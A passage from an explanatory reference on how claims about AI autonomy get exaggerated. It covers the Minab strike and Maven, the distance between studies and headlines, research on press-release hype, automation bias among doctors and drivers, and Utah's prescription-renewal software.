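The earliest explanation was outdated intelligence. A source quoted in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* said Central Command had used target coordinates based on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts for overlooking new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. They thought AI might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search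 would have found the school. But much of this account describes how the military normally selects targets, and Albergotti published it only 18 days after the attack.

Later leaks pointed to several other failures. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed because the military's computer systems weren't connected. Three people told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development software, which would mean that people overrode justified automated warnings.

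EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources, who took part in the internal review, also said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. They said military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it in its recommendations for the first day. Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had suffered staff cuts, did not assess the site. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.

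These accounts mostly fit together. A program that recommends targets from a database will recommend a school if the database lists it as a barracks, and Palantir can truthfully say that such a program worked as designed. The staff might still have missed the error if they had compiled the list more slowly and by hand. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, using little or no AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

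The headlines were less balanced. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) covered a review that the Pentagon had not released, and the article's own summary also listed outdated intelligence and reduced staffing. Albergotti's headline made the opposite mistake by ruling AI out.

### Who gets the blame

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in Minab. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in June that a human makes the final decision, though he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The leaks support them, as none describes Maven ordering or carrying out an attack. But a human makes the final decision whether an officer compares new satellite images with old ones or approves a long list in a hurry. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie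 Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that the time available for review is "exceedingly small". Under such pressure, people may rely on software, as drivers and doctors sometimes do.

Saying the machine decided can shift blame away from the officials who ignored warnings or cut the civilian-harm team, while saying a human decided can shift it away from the companies that supplied the software. Iran also has an interest in the question. It has accused the United States of using Maven and Claude in the war, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026), and presents the use of AI as a further violation of international law.

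Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argued in Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that commanders are always accountable for the weapons they use, including those that operate without supervision. He considered the debate about the first killing by a robot misguided because it distracted from whether the attackers had used the drones lawfully. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) similarly treated the use of outdated intelligence in the Minab strike as the US military's failure to take all feasible precautions. On this view, finding out what Maven contributed would help prevent another such strike, but it would not relieve the military of responsibility for this one.

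## Where exaggeration enters between a study and its headline

In five of the six cases described so far, the exaggeration began with the people responsible for the system or the prediction. In the sixth, the Libyan drone story, it began with news reports.

| Case | Narrowest true statement | Widest published version | Where the two first parted | Parts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot surgery | A robot clipped and cut two tubes on each of eight pig gallbladders outside the body, after people had prepared the tissue | A robot removes organs by itself with a 100% success rate | Researchers' project page and university press release | Task, setting, comparator, human role |
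| Microsoft's diagnostic system | On difficult journal cases, a program was right about four times as often as lone generalists without reference materials | The program is up to four times as accurate as doctors | Company announcement | Comparator |
| Harvard emergency study | From the triage records of 76 admitted patients, a model listed the right diagnosis more often than two internists did | AI out-diagnoses doctors in the emergency room | Title of the first version of the paper ("superhuman") | Comparator, human role |
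| Radiology | In one Swedish study, software read screening mammograms as well as two radiologists | AI will do everything radiologists can do within five years | A researcher's remark at a conference | Task |
| Self-driving cars | The car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road | The car needs no action from the person in the driver's seat | Product name | Human role |
| Autonomous weapons | UN investigators listed a drone that can attack without a link to its operator among the weapons used in Libya | A drone acted on its own and killed a person | News reports | Human role, outcome |

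These cases became well known partly because someone exaggerated, so five out of six is not an estimate of how often the source is to blame. Some headlines were exaggerated even though the source was careful. This happened with UC San Diego's humanoids, which were teleoperated, and with Microsoft, which disclosed that the doctors in its comparison had no reference materials.

The description of the human role changed in four of the six cases, more often than any other part of the claim. This is probably because a writer can leave people out of a sentence about a machine and the sentence still looks complete.

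### One press release and the stories that followed

The Johns Hopkins press release about the gallbladder robot shows how a claim can grow within a single document. Healthcare in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help* reprinted it almost unchanged. The release's first sentence correctly describes the task as "a lengthy phase of a gallbladder removal" but exaggerates the robot's independence with "without human help". Further down, the university calls the 17 steps of that phase "the gallbladder removal procedure" and says the robot performed it "with 100% accuracy". Near the end, it says the team would like to progress to "a complete autonomous surgery", which implies that the robot had not yet performed one.

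Journalists therefore had a narrow and a broad description to choose from. The abstract of *SRT-H* also contained both, with "fully autonomously" one sentence before "step-level autonomy". Musto's article for the *Independent*, *A robot might perform your next surgery*, opened with "a realistic surgery" and mentioned the phase in the next sentence. Electronics360's *Robot performs first fully autonomous gallbladder surgery without human assistance* (2025) used the broad description in its headline and the narrow one in its first sentence.

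Some mistakes that look like the outlets' own were already in the release, including the "100% accuracy" claim in Electronics360 and the statement in Cosmos that the training videos showed Johns Hopkins surgeons.

New Atlas' *Autonomous robot surgeon removes organs with 100% success rate* exaggerated the study most. The university had called the pig organ a "lifelike patient", which New Atlas took to mean "a realistic human-like model". It then reported the one experiment as two, describing eight complete gallbladder removals on such models and an earlier, separate success on pig organs.

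Repetition can also make a claim more accurate. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* describes a system that works "with only routine help from humans", which is closer to what happened than the wording of the release.

### How closely health news follows press releases

The best evidence on where exaggeration starts comes from health news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. They compared the releases with the journal articles behind them and with the 668 national news stories that resulted.

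The researchers coded three kinds of claim: advice to readers, causal claims based only on a correlation, and conclusions about humans drawn from animals, cells or simulations. They ranked causal claims on a seven-point scale. Saying that wine "is associated with" cancer ranks below saying that it "might increase" the risk, which ranks below saying that it "increases" the risk. They counted a press release or news story as exaggerated if its claim was stronger than the journal article's.

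In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 releases that the same universities issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. This time two people independently coded every document.

| Type of claim | Years | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
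|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause from correlation | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Cause from correlation | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to humans | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animals to humans | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

For causal claims and animal research, the news closely followed the release in both periods. Judging by the 2011 figures, roughly 70% to 85% of exaggerated news stories, depending on the type of claim, came after a release that exaggerated in the same way. Journalists still added some exaggeration of their own.

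This association doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists might each exaggerate a striking result independently. Sumner and colleagues consider this less likely, because several lines of evidence suggest that journalists get most of their science news from releases. Only an experiment that changes the releases can distinguish between the two explanations, and researchers have since run one.

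The link for advice disappeared in the replication, possibly because the researchers' definition was too crude. Bratton and colleagues give the example of a study linking chocolate to a lower risk of disease. A journalist may responsibly add that readers shouldn't eat too much chocolate, but this counts as exaggerated advice under that definition.

Exaggeration about animal research fell from 36% to 21% of the relevant releases. Most of the universities had meanwhile joined a public commitment to mention animals in their releases about animal research. This may explain the fall, but the researchers did not test this, and part of the difference could be due to chance.

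Bratton and colleagues report that Dutch researchers examined 129 university press releases and 185 news articles from 2015 and also found a strong link between exaggeration in the two. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined releases from prominent journals. Those exaggerated somewhat less often than the universities' releases, at 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims, according to *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, a German analysis of medical news.

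These studies did not cover AI or claims about autonomy. The closest parallel in them is applying animal results to humans, which changes the setting in the same way as calling a pig's gallbladder a lifelike patient. They also judged accuracy against the journal article, so they could not detect exaggeration in the article itself.

### Exaggeration in the papers themselves

Research on medical AI suggests this happens often. The *BMJ* review described in the radiology section found many confident abstracts based on weak studies. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* reviewed 62 papers from 2019 on software that predicts how cancer patients will fare. In 35 of them (56%), the researchers used at least one word the reviewers considered too strong or leading.

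Promotional language has also become more common in science generally. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) counted how often 139 "hype terms" appeared in the abstracts of 17 million papers published between 2000 and 2024. The frequency rose in all 23 fields, and computer science now has the highest. The rise accelerated from 2023, when researchers began to use language models widely. Abstracts with many words typical of AI-written text contained about 30% more hype terms than abstracts with few, so the models may be adding some of the hype. However, the list includes words such as "novel", "effective" and "significant", which are often accurate, so the count can't show how many claims went beyond their evidence.

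Exaggeration also enters when researchers test one model and draw conclusions about all of AI. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) analysed 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts stated conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested, and that this is becoming more common.

The models were usually behind the best available at the time of testing. The median paper's model scored 10.45 points below the leader on an index that combines many capability tests. That gap is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which were released nine months apart. For most papers, however, the researchers had to estimate the testing date. The median gap was only 3.5 points among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index.

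Generalising from one model can make AI look better or worse than it is. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study in which a small, outdated model does badly and a newspaper reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". The headline would be too pessimistic if newer models could do the task. When a model does well, generalising produces the claim that "AI" beats doctors, which seems to cover every medical chatbot a reader might use. The audit did not rerun any tests with newer models, so it can't show how many published conclusions would change.

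### How the media describe medical AI

*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of how people describe language models in health. The researchers collected 21,773 items from December 2022 to December 2024: 2,254 news articles, 634 research press releases, 3,559 YouTube videos, 3,272 TikTok videos and 12,054 Reddit posts. They used a word-counting program to score emotional tone and a language model to label which risks each item mentioned. The language model identified risks with reasonable but not high accuracy on 100 items that people had also labelled.

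The tone was positive on average in most channels and became more positive over time. The exception was news, which was roughly neutral. 79% of news articles mentioned problems with the quality of information, such as invented facts or bias, compared with 57% of press releases. Fewer than 3% of either explained that a language model generates its answers from probabilities instead of looking them up.

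In this sample, the news was more cautious than the releases, so the results don't support the idea that journalists simply strip the caution out of what scientists tell them. But the news articles did not necessarily cover the same studies as the releases, and the researchers had excluded outlets with poor reputations for accuracy. They also measured tone and content, not truth. Tone doesn't show whether an article is accurate, since even a gloomy one can exaggerate what the software does by itself.

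TikTok and Reddit users mentioned risks much less often and wrote more about emotional support and therapy. They also gave the most extreme descriptions of software as a person, such as a chatbot that "cares about me". Most items in all five channels still referred to language models as things.

Two other content analyses also found a largely favourable tone. *Quality of science journalism in the age of Artificial Intelligence* closely examined ten news articles about AI from each of four European countries. The researchers judged 28 of the 40 to be positive or mainly positive, and found that 16 offered no range of perspectives. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press before and after the launch* covered 1,466 news items and describes the change after ChatGPT's release as a move "from concern to optimism".

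Nobody appears to have compared a large set of headlines about AI beating doctors with their press releases and studies, as Sumner's group did for health news. The case histories in this reference show that exaggeration can enter at any of these steps, but without such a study we can't say how often it enters at each one.

### Who gains from exaggerating

People at every step have a reason to exaggerate, but the evidence for most of these motives is indirect.

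| Who | What is documented | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Some admitted in a survey that their press releases exaggerated | They do so to win funding or reviewers' attention |
| Universities and journals | Both issue releases that go beyond the articles | Competition with other institutions drives this |
| Companies | Tesla charges for Full Self-Driving, and the drone maker STM advertised autonomy to buyers | The wording raised sales or the share price |
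| Journalists | They have to produce more articles in less time | They choose stronger headlines to attract readers |

Sumner and colleagues assign most of the responsibility to scientists, because universities rarely issue a release that the scientists haven't approved. They think the underlying causes are competition between universities and time pressure on journalists. This is their informed judgment, since the study measured wording, not motives. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that researchers use hype to compete for reviewers' attention.

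The link to funding is also indirect. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a guide for language-AI researchers who talk to journalists, notes that communicating research encourages public support for funding it. That gives researchers a reason to seek publicity, but accurate publicity might work as well as exaggerated publicity. The guide also treats unsustainable expectations as one of the main challenges in talking to journalists.

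Exaggeration may not bring a press release much extra coverage. In the 2011 sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The difference was also seven percentage points for advice and for animal research. In the replication, the differences were 12 points for advice, 1 for causal claims and 9 for animal research. Chance could explain any one of these six results, but all of them favour the exaggerated releases. In the Dutch study, exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.04). A modest advantage seems plausible, but exaggeration may not be the cause. People may be more tempted to exaggerate newsworthy studies, and none of this research compared two versions of the same release.

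Scientists and press officers may also fear that caveats will put journalists off, but Sumner and colleagues found no sign of this. Releases that included a caveat about a causal claim led to news 69% of the time, compared with 51% for those without one. However, few releases had caveats, and press officers may have added them mainly to stories sure to attract interest.

Companies' motives are hard to test. A listed company benefits if investors believe its product is nearly autonomous, but none of the six cases includes evidence that executives chose their words to raise the share price. Incentives can also lead a company to play down autonomy, as STM did with its drone after the UN report.

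### Can a bold claim make itself true?

Some people defend bold early claims because they attract money and talent, which may later make the claims true. Self-driving cars are the best example. Ten years after Tesla introduced the name "Full Self-Driving", its taxis drive without supervision, although the cars it sells still need it. Buyers who paid for the feature presumably helped fund that progress. Many AI forecasts that once sounded exaggerated have also come true, some sooner than experts expected.

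This argument supports ambitious forecasts, but it is a weak defense of misdescribing a product already on sale. Someone who bought a Tesla in 2016 needed to know whether they had to watch the road at the time. A company can tell investors what it hopes to build in five years and still tell drivers what their car does today.

The exaggeration also wasn't necessary for the technology to succeed. Waymo had driverless taxis years before Tesla, without first selling people supervised cars under a name that implied they could drive themselves. One example can't show which approach works faster, and the six cases don't allow a direct comparison of how much money accurate and inflated claims attract.

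Bold claims can also drive talent away, as may have happened with medical students and radiology.

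## How overestimating a system changes the way people supervise it

Doctors and drivers still supervise most of the systems that inflated claims describe. Someone who believes such a claim may supervise less carefully, so a machine that rarely errs could cause more harm than a less reliable one that people watch closely. Experiments with drivers support much of this argument. Experiments with doctors show that wrong advice from software often misleads them, but they don't show that publicity about AI is the reason.

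### From a claim to a missed error

An inflated claim can lead supervisors to expect fewer errors and check less, so more errors get through. When a rare, serious failure occurs, they may be looking elsewhere or out of practice, and react too late.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, suggest why doctors who overestimate a system would check it less. A doctor normally treats a second opinion as one more piece of evidence, but one who considers the machine a superior judge may accept its answer instead of weighing the evidence, and so become little more than a "signing authority". They cite research in children's medicine in which some participants saw an AI explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". They also warn against inferring broad competence from one success,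 such as trusting software with rare lung diseases because it detects pneumonia well. Their paper is a conceptual argument, so it can't show how common such reasoning is.

A better machine could lead to worse results if its supervisor becomes less vigilant. Suppose that a system errs in 2% of cases and its supervisor catches 90% of the errors, so that errors get through in 0.2% of cases. A new version errs half as often, but the supervisor has heard how good it is and now catches only 60% of the errors, so that they get through in 0.4% of cases.

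- old version: 2% × 10% = 0.2% of cases
- new version: 1% × 40% = 0.4% of cases

Twice as many errors get past the supervisor with the new version, even though it makes half as many. The outcome depends on how far the catch rate falls. If it fell only to 80%, the two versions would be equally safe, because the supervisor would miss twice the share of half as many errors. If the machine's error rate fell below 0.2%, fewer errors would get through than with the old version even if the supervisor stopped checking altogether.

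### What drivers think they may do

*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* describes a survey in which the IIHS, the insurers' research body, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, identified by name but not by manufacturer. InsideEVs' *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot* reports that 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% for "ProPilot Assist" and 27% for "Super Cruise". Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. *What's in a name*, the paper on the survey, reports in its abstract that drivers were more likely to consider each behaviour safe with Autopilot than with any other system.

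Autopilot was already famous, so the answers may reflect years of news coverage as well as the name itself. Some of the drivers also underestimated Cadillac's Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving but requires the driver to keep watching the road.

Owners ranked the systems differently. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), an IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of three systems, found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Super Cruise had the highest figure even though its name suggests less autonomy than "Autopilot" does.

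Marketing may still have contributed, since Cadillac's commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. But drivers also learn to take their hands off the wheel by using a car that allows it. The three groups of owners differed in age and sex too, and people who already trust automation may be more likely to buy it. The survey can't separate these causes. A later IIHS survey of 1,260 owners, *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, focused on how the systems were designed.

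Participants in *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, an on-road study of partially automated cars, reported that they didn't use the automation to do other things and that they held back from using it on winding roads and in heavy traffic. They may have presented themselves favourably, but so may respondents to the IIHS surveys, where this would make the figures too low.

### Same car, different description

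To test whether a claim causes inattention, researchers have to change what people hear and keep the machine the same. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) describes such a test on 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that emphasised its abilities and convenience, while the other half learned about "DriveAssist" from material that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both groups then drove the same Cadillac, with its logos removed or covered, for about 31 miles on a motorway.

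Nearly everyone in both groups understood that they had to watch the road. But the AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe that the car could avoid vehicles beside it, although all the material said it couldn't. This group spent more of the drive with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. When the system switched off unexpectedly, they were also more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 134 metres in five seconds.

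Neither version contained false statements or left out important safety information, so changing the name and emphasis was enough to alter behaviour. Because the researchers changed both together, the experiment can't show how much the name contributed. Many of the differences in belief between the groups persisted after participants drove the car, and some grew.

*Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) separated drivers' expectations from the system's performance more strictly. The researchers modified an Infiniti to provide either strong or weak steering assistance, and trained 96 drivers to expect one or the other, sometimes wrongly. The participants drove on public roads and then on a test track, where the researchers asked them to text and watch videos during some laps. Midway through the track session,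 the car either drifted out of its lane or came up behind a slow vehicle that had been hidden from view.

Just before this event, drivers in the group with high expectations had about three times the odds of having their hands off the wheel most of the time, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 9.4). High expectations also led drivers to look away from the road more, by about six percentage points, but only when the steering assistance really was strong. This suggests that a claim affects attention most when the driver's experience seems to confirm it.

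Expectations had no detectable effect on how quickly the drivers dealt with the emergency. In 13 cases the driver had not reacted after six seconds, and the experimenter stepped in. Some drivers watched a slow vehicle ahead but didn't brake, because they wanted to "see what the car would do". This is also a failure of supervision, but it can't be detected by measuring where people look.

A simulator experiment with 40 people found more serious consequences. Before using a Level 3 system, they read an introduction meant either to raise or to lower their trust in it. Those in the high-trust group watched the road less. In a critical situation, they took back control about 1.2 seconds later on average than the low-trust group, and six hit an obstacle, while nobody in the low-trust group did. Drivers are allowed to look away from the road at Level 3, so the result doesn't transfer directly to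 the Level 2 cars in the other two experiments.

Together, these three experiments provide good evidence that a description changes what drivers believe about a system and how closely they supervise it, but the evidence that it slows their reactions is mixed. All three were short, so they can't show how long the effect lasts in someone who drives the same car every day.

More accurate descriptions can help people understand their role, but some confusion remains. In *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) showed 37 employees of a German road institute displays for seven systems. Some saw marketing-style names such as "Ultimate Pilot", and others saw descriptive names such as "Automated Mode" with short reminders of the driver's duties. Those who saw the descriptive version answered 73% of questions about the user's role correctly, compared with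 50% for those who saw the marketing-style names. For questions about which activities the systems permitted, the figures were 53% and 44%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical researchers have mostly studied what happens when the machine is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes the best-known experiment on this bias, a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

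*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment on aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. The table shows how they did when the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Experience of the readers | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated normal, no AI | Brain scans rated normal, false AI finding |
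|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

More experienced readers were misled less in both experiments, but in the mammogram study even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The brain-scan percentages come from only 30 readings per group, so the perfect stability of the most experienced readers could be partly luck. The mammogram figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so some of the fall in accuracy may reflect the loss of useful help. The mammogram suggestions were also wrong in 12 cases out of 40, and no hospital would knowingly keep a tool with that error rate.

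Experts who commit to their own judgment first seem to change it less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated whether the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw the AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times. They gave up a correct judgment in 38 of these and corrected a mistake in 29. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

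Language models can mislead even doctors trained in the models' weaknesses. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given error-free advice.

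The trial had no group without AI, so the doctors with faulty advice might have done worse partly because they missed out on three correct answers, and not only because the faulty advice misled them. A comparison with unaided doctors would separate the two effects. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, describes an earlier randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations did make clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations of the AI's output didn't eliminate the effect.

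### Is publicity to blame?

None of these medical experiments varied what the doctors had heard about AI, so the results might have been the same if the doctors had never read any news about it. A doctor may follow a wrong suggestion because they are inexperienced, tired or unsure about a difficult image, or because the software has been right so far. Dratsch's figures therefore do not prove that hype makes radiologists careless.

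In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) tried to change doctors' attitudes to AI. In one of their two experiments, radiologists watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both, while others watched no video. They then assessed 15 mammograms with an AI suggestion for each breast, and 8 of the 30 suggestions were wrong. Across both experiments, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. They tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong, and the videos made little difference.

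The result counts against the idea that talking AI up or down determines how radiologists use it. But a short video about AI in general may be too weak to change views that a specialist has formed over years, and it made no claim about the specific tool the radiologists were using. The AAA drivers, by contrast, were new to the technology and heard about the specific car they were going to drive. Publicity probably has the most influence on people who have little other information.

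Patients and other members of the public may therefore be more vulnerable than doctors. Lack and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues' 2026 dermatology experiments, in which lay people who saw AI explanations showed more automation bias, whereas experienced doctors better resisted wrong advice. Participants in Bean and colleagues' chatbot trial also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad. Neither study measured the effect of publicity.

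### The cost of trusting too little

Distrust also causes errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* allows a direct comparison between these errors and those caused by overreliance. In this skin disease experiment, mentioned earlier, doctors first answered alone. They then saw the answer of a program called CORA, with passages from its sources, and could revise their own. The first two rows of the table are the study's results, and the other two are calculated from its counts.

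| How the final answer is chosen | Correct answers out of 736 |
|---|---|
| The doctor answers alone | 521 (70.8%) |
| The doctor sees CORA's answer and decides | 608 (82.6%) |
| The doctor always accepts CORA's answer | 644 (87.5%) |
| The doctor switches only when CORA is right | 692 (94.0%) |

The doctors in this experiment would have done better by accepting every answer CORA gave than by using their own judgment. They lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. When CORA was right and the doctor was initially wrong, the doctor kept a wrong answer in 61 of 171 cases. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases.

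Other trials support this. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the gap already described between GPT-4 alone and doctors who could consult it. The doctors may have dismissed good answers, or not known how to get them. According to *AI Consilium*, AI did improve doctors' scores in two later trials, but doctors with AI still didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. The Kenyan clinical officers also seldom followed sound warnings in full.

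Relying on a good system is often rational. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which AI software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. In 32 observations, pathologists became less accurate after seeing the software's output, but only 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Pathologists' accuracy improved more often than it fell. A pathologist who had ignored the software to avoid automation bias would probably have made more mistakes.

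The earlier calculation leaves out such harmful overriding. Suppose again that a machine errs in 1% of cases and the supervisor catches 90% of the errors, but also wrongly overturns 1% of the machine's correct outputs. The total is now

1% × 10% + 99% × 1% = 0.1% + 0.99% ≈ 1.1%

This is slightly worse than the 1% error rate the machine would have with no supervisor. As a machine becomes more accurate, its correct outputs outnumber its errors by more, so a small rate of unjustified overriding does more damage. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but a supervisor who prevents one death and causes several needless repeat scans may still be worth having.

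### What calibrated belief would require

A supervisor's belief is calibrated when confidence in the system matches how well it performs. About the right amount of trust on average isn't enough. The doctors using CORA accepted its correct advice in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted its incorrect advice in 65% of the cases where they had been right. These rates were similar, but the doctors' decisions depended heavily on whether they thought the cited passages supported the answer. They resisted 23 of 25 wrong answers when they saw no support, but only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one passage supported the answer.

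Doctors using an AI system need to know which of its answers to doubt. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one way to help them. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training received six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which cue helped, but only the traffic light could direct attention to particular cases.

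Supervisors can't easily learn about rare failures from their own experience. By the calculation used for the gallbladder robot, a driver who has made 299 trips without a failure can rule out only failure rates above about 1% per trip. For someone who makes 500 trips a year, a 1% rate would mean about five failures. Drivers therefore need failure rates from many cars, broken down by conditions such as fog or low sun. Doctors need the equivalent for different kinds of patient, and a realistic idea of how often doctors themselves are wrong.

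Accurate figures can also make people relax. In the example of the improved machine, the supervisor might have cut back too far on checking even after being told only the truth, that the new version errs half as often. People may also understand a duty and still fail to carry it out. Almost all the drivers in the AAA experiment knew they had to pay attention, but some took more than five seconds to respond when the car handed back control.

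## Effects on public trust and on policy

Inflated claims may influence voters and legislators more than drivers and doctors, who can at least watch the systems they supervise. Voters and legislators often have only the news, advertisements and chatbots to judge by. The evidence that such claims change public trust is limited and mixed. Their effect on policy is easier to trace. In Utah, a company's claim about its software went into a state agreement that lets the software renew prescriptions.

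### Trust and belief about ability

People can be unwilling to rely on a system they think is capable, and they can rely on one that is less capable than they think. AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asks US drivers whether they would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in it. In early 2025, 13% said they would and about six in ten said they were afraid to. Yet in the insurers' survey about system names, nearly half thought hands-free driving with Autopilot would be safe. The surveys used different samples and questions, so they don't show that the same people hold both views. But someone could easily be too wary of driverless taxis and still pay too little attention in a car that needs a driver.

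Attitudes to medical AI seem warmer. Zhou and colleagues cite a large international survey by Busch and colleagues, in which most patients viewed AI in healthcare positively, though views varied with background and familiarity with technology. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that Americans generally see AI as warm and competent, and increasingly so. People who view AI favourably may still not agree to treatment without a doctor. In a randomised experiment by Yang and colleagues, clinicians were enthusiastic about AI in healthcare generally, but rated doctors who used generative AI as their main decision-making tool as significantly less skilled.

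Zhou and colleagues also point to research suggesting that public attitudes to new technology can "mirror the news media's stance". The news may shape opinion, but journalists may also write what their readers already think. In the experiments described earlier, changing the description of a car changed what drivers believed about it, while videos about AI hardly affected radiologists. Neither experiment measured support for regulation.

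### Trust after a failure

When the public learns that a company exaggerated, trust in better systems might suffer too. AAA's surveys allow a rough check because they were done before and after the Cruise crash of October 2023 and the reports about Cruise's remote staff. The share of drivers who would trust a self-driving vehicle was 9% in early 2023, down from 15% a year earlier, and was still 9% in early 2024. Cruise's troubles therefore had no visible effect nationally, but trust was already too low to fall much further, and a national survey could miss a change in San Francisco.

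People's behaviour suggests that one company's failure need not ruin another. After Cruise failed, Waymo, its competitor in San Francisco, set a record for rides in California, though its passengers chose to ride and so don't represent the public. Direct experience may matter more than news. Patients who chatted with Google's AMIE became more positive about AI, though they had volunteered for the study and a doctor was watching.

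### Utah's prescription programme

In January 2026 Utah announced that software from Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The patient proves their identity, photographs the label of their medicine and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. The software checks the prescription against a national database, then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

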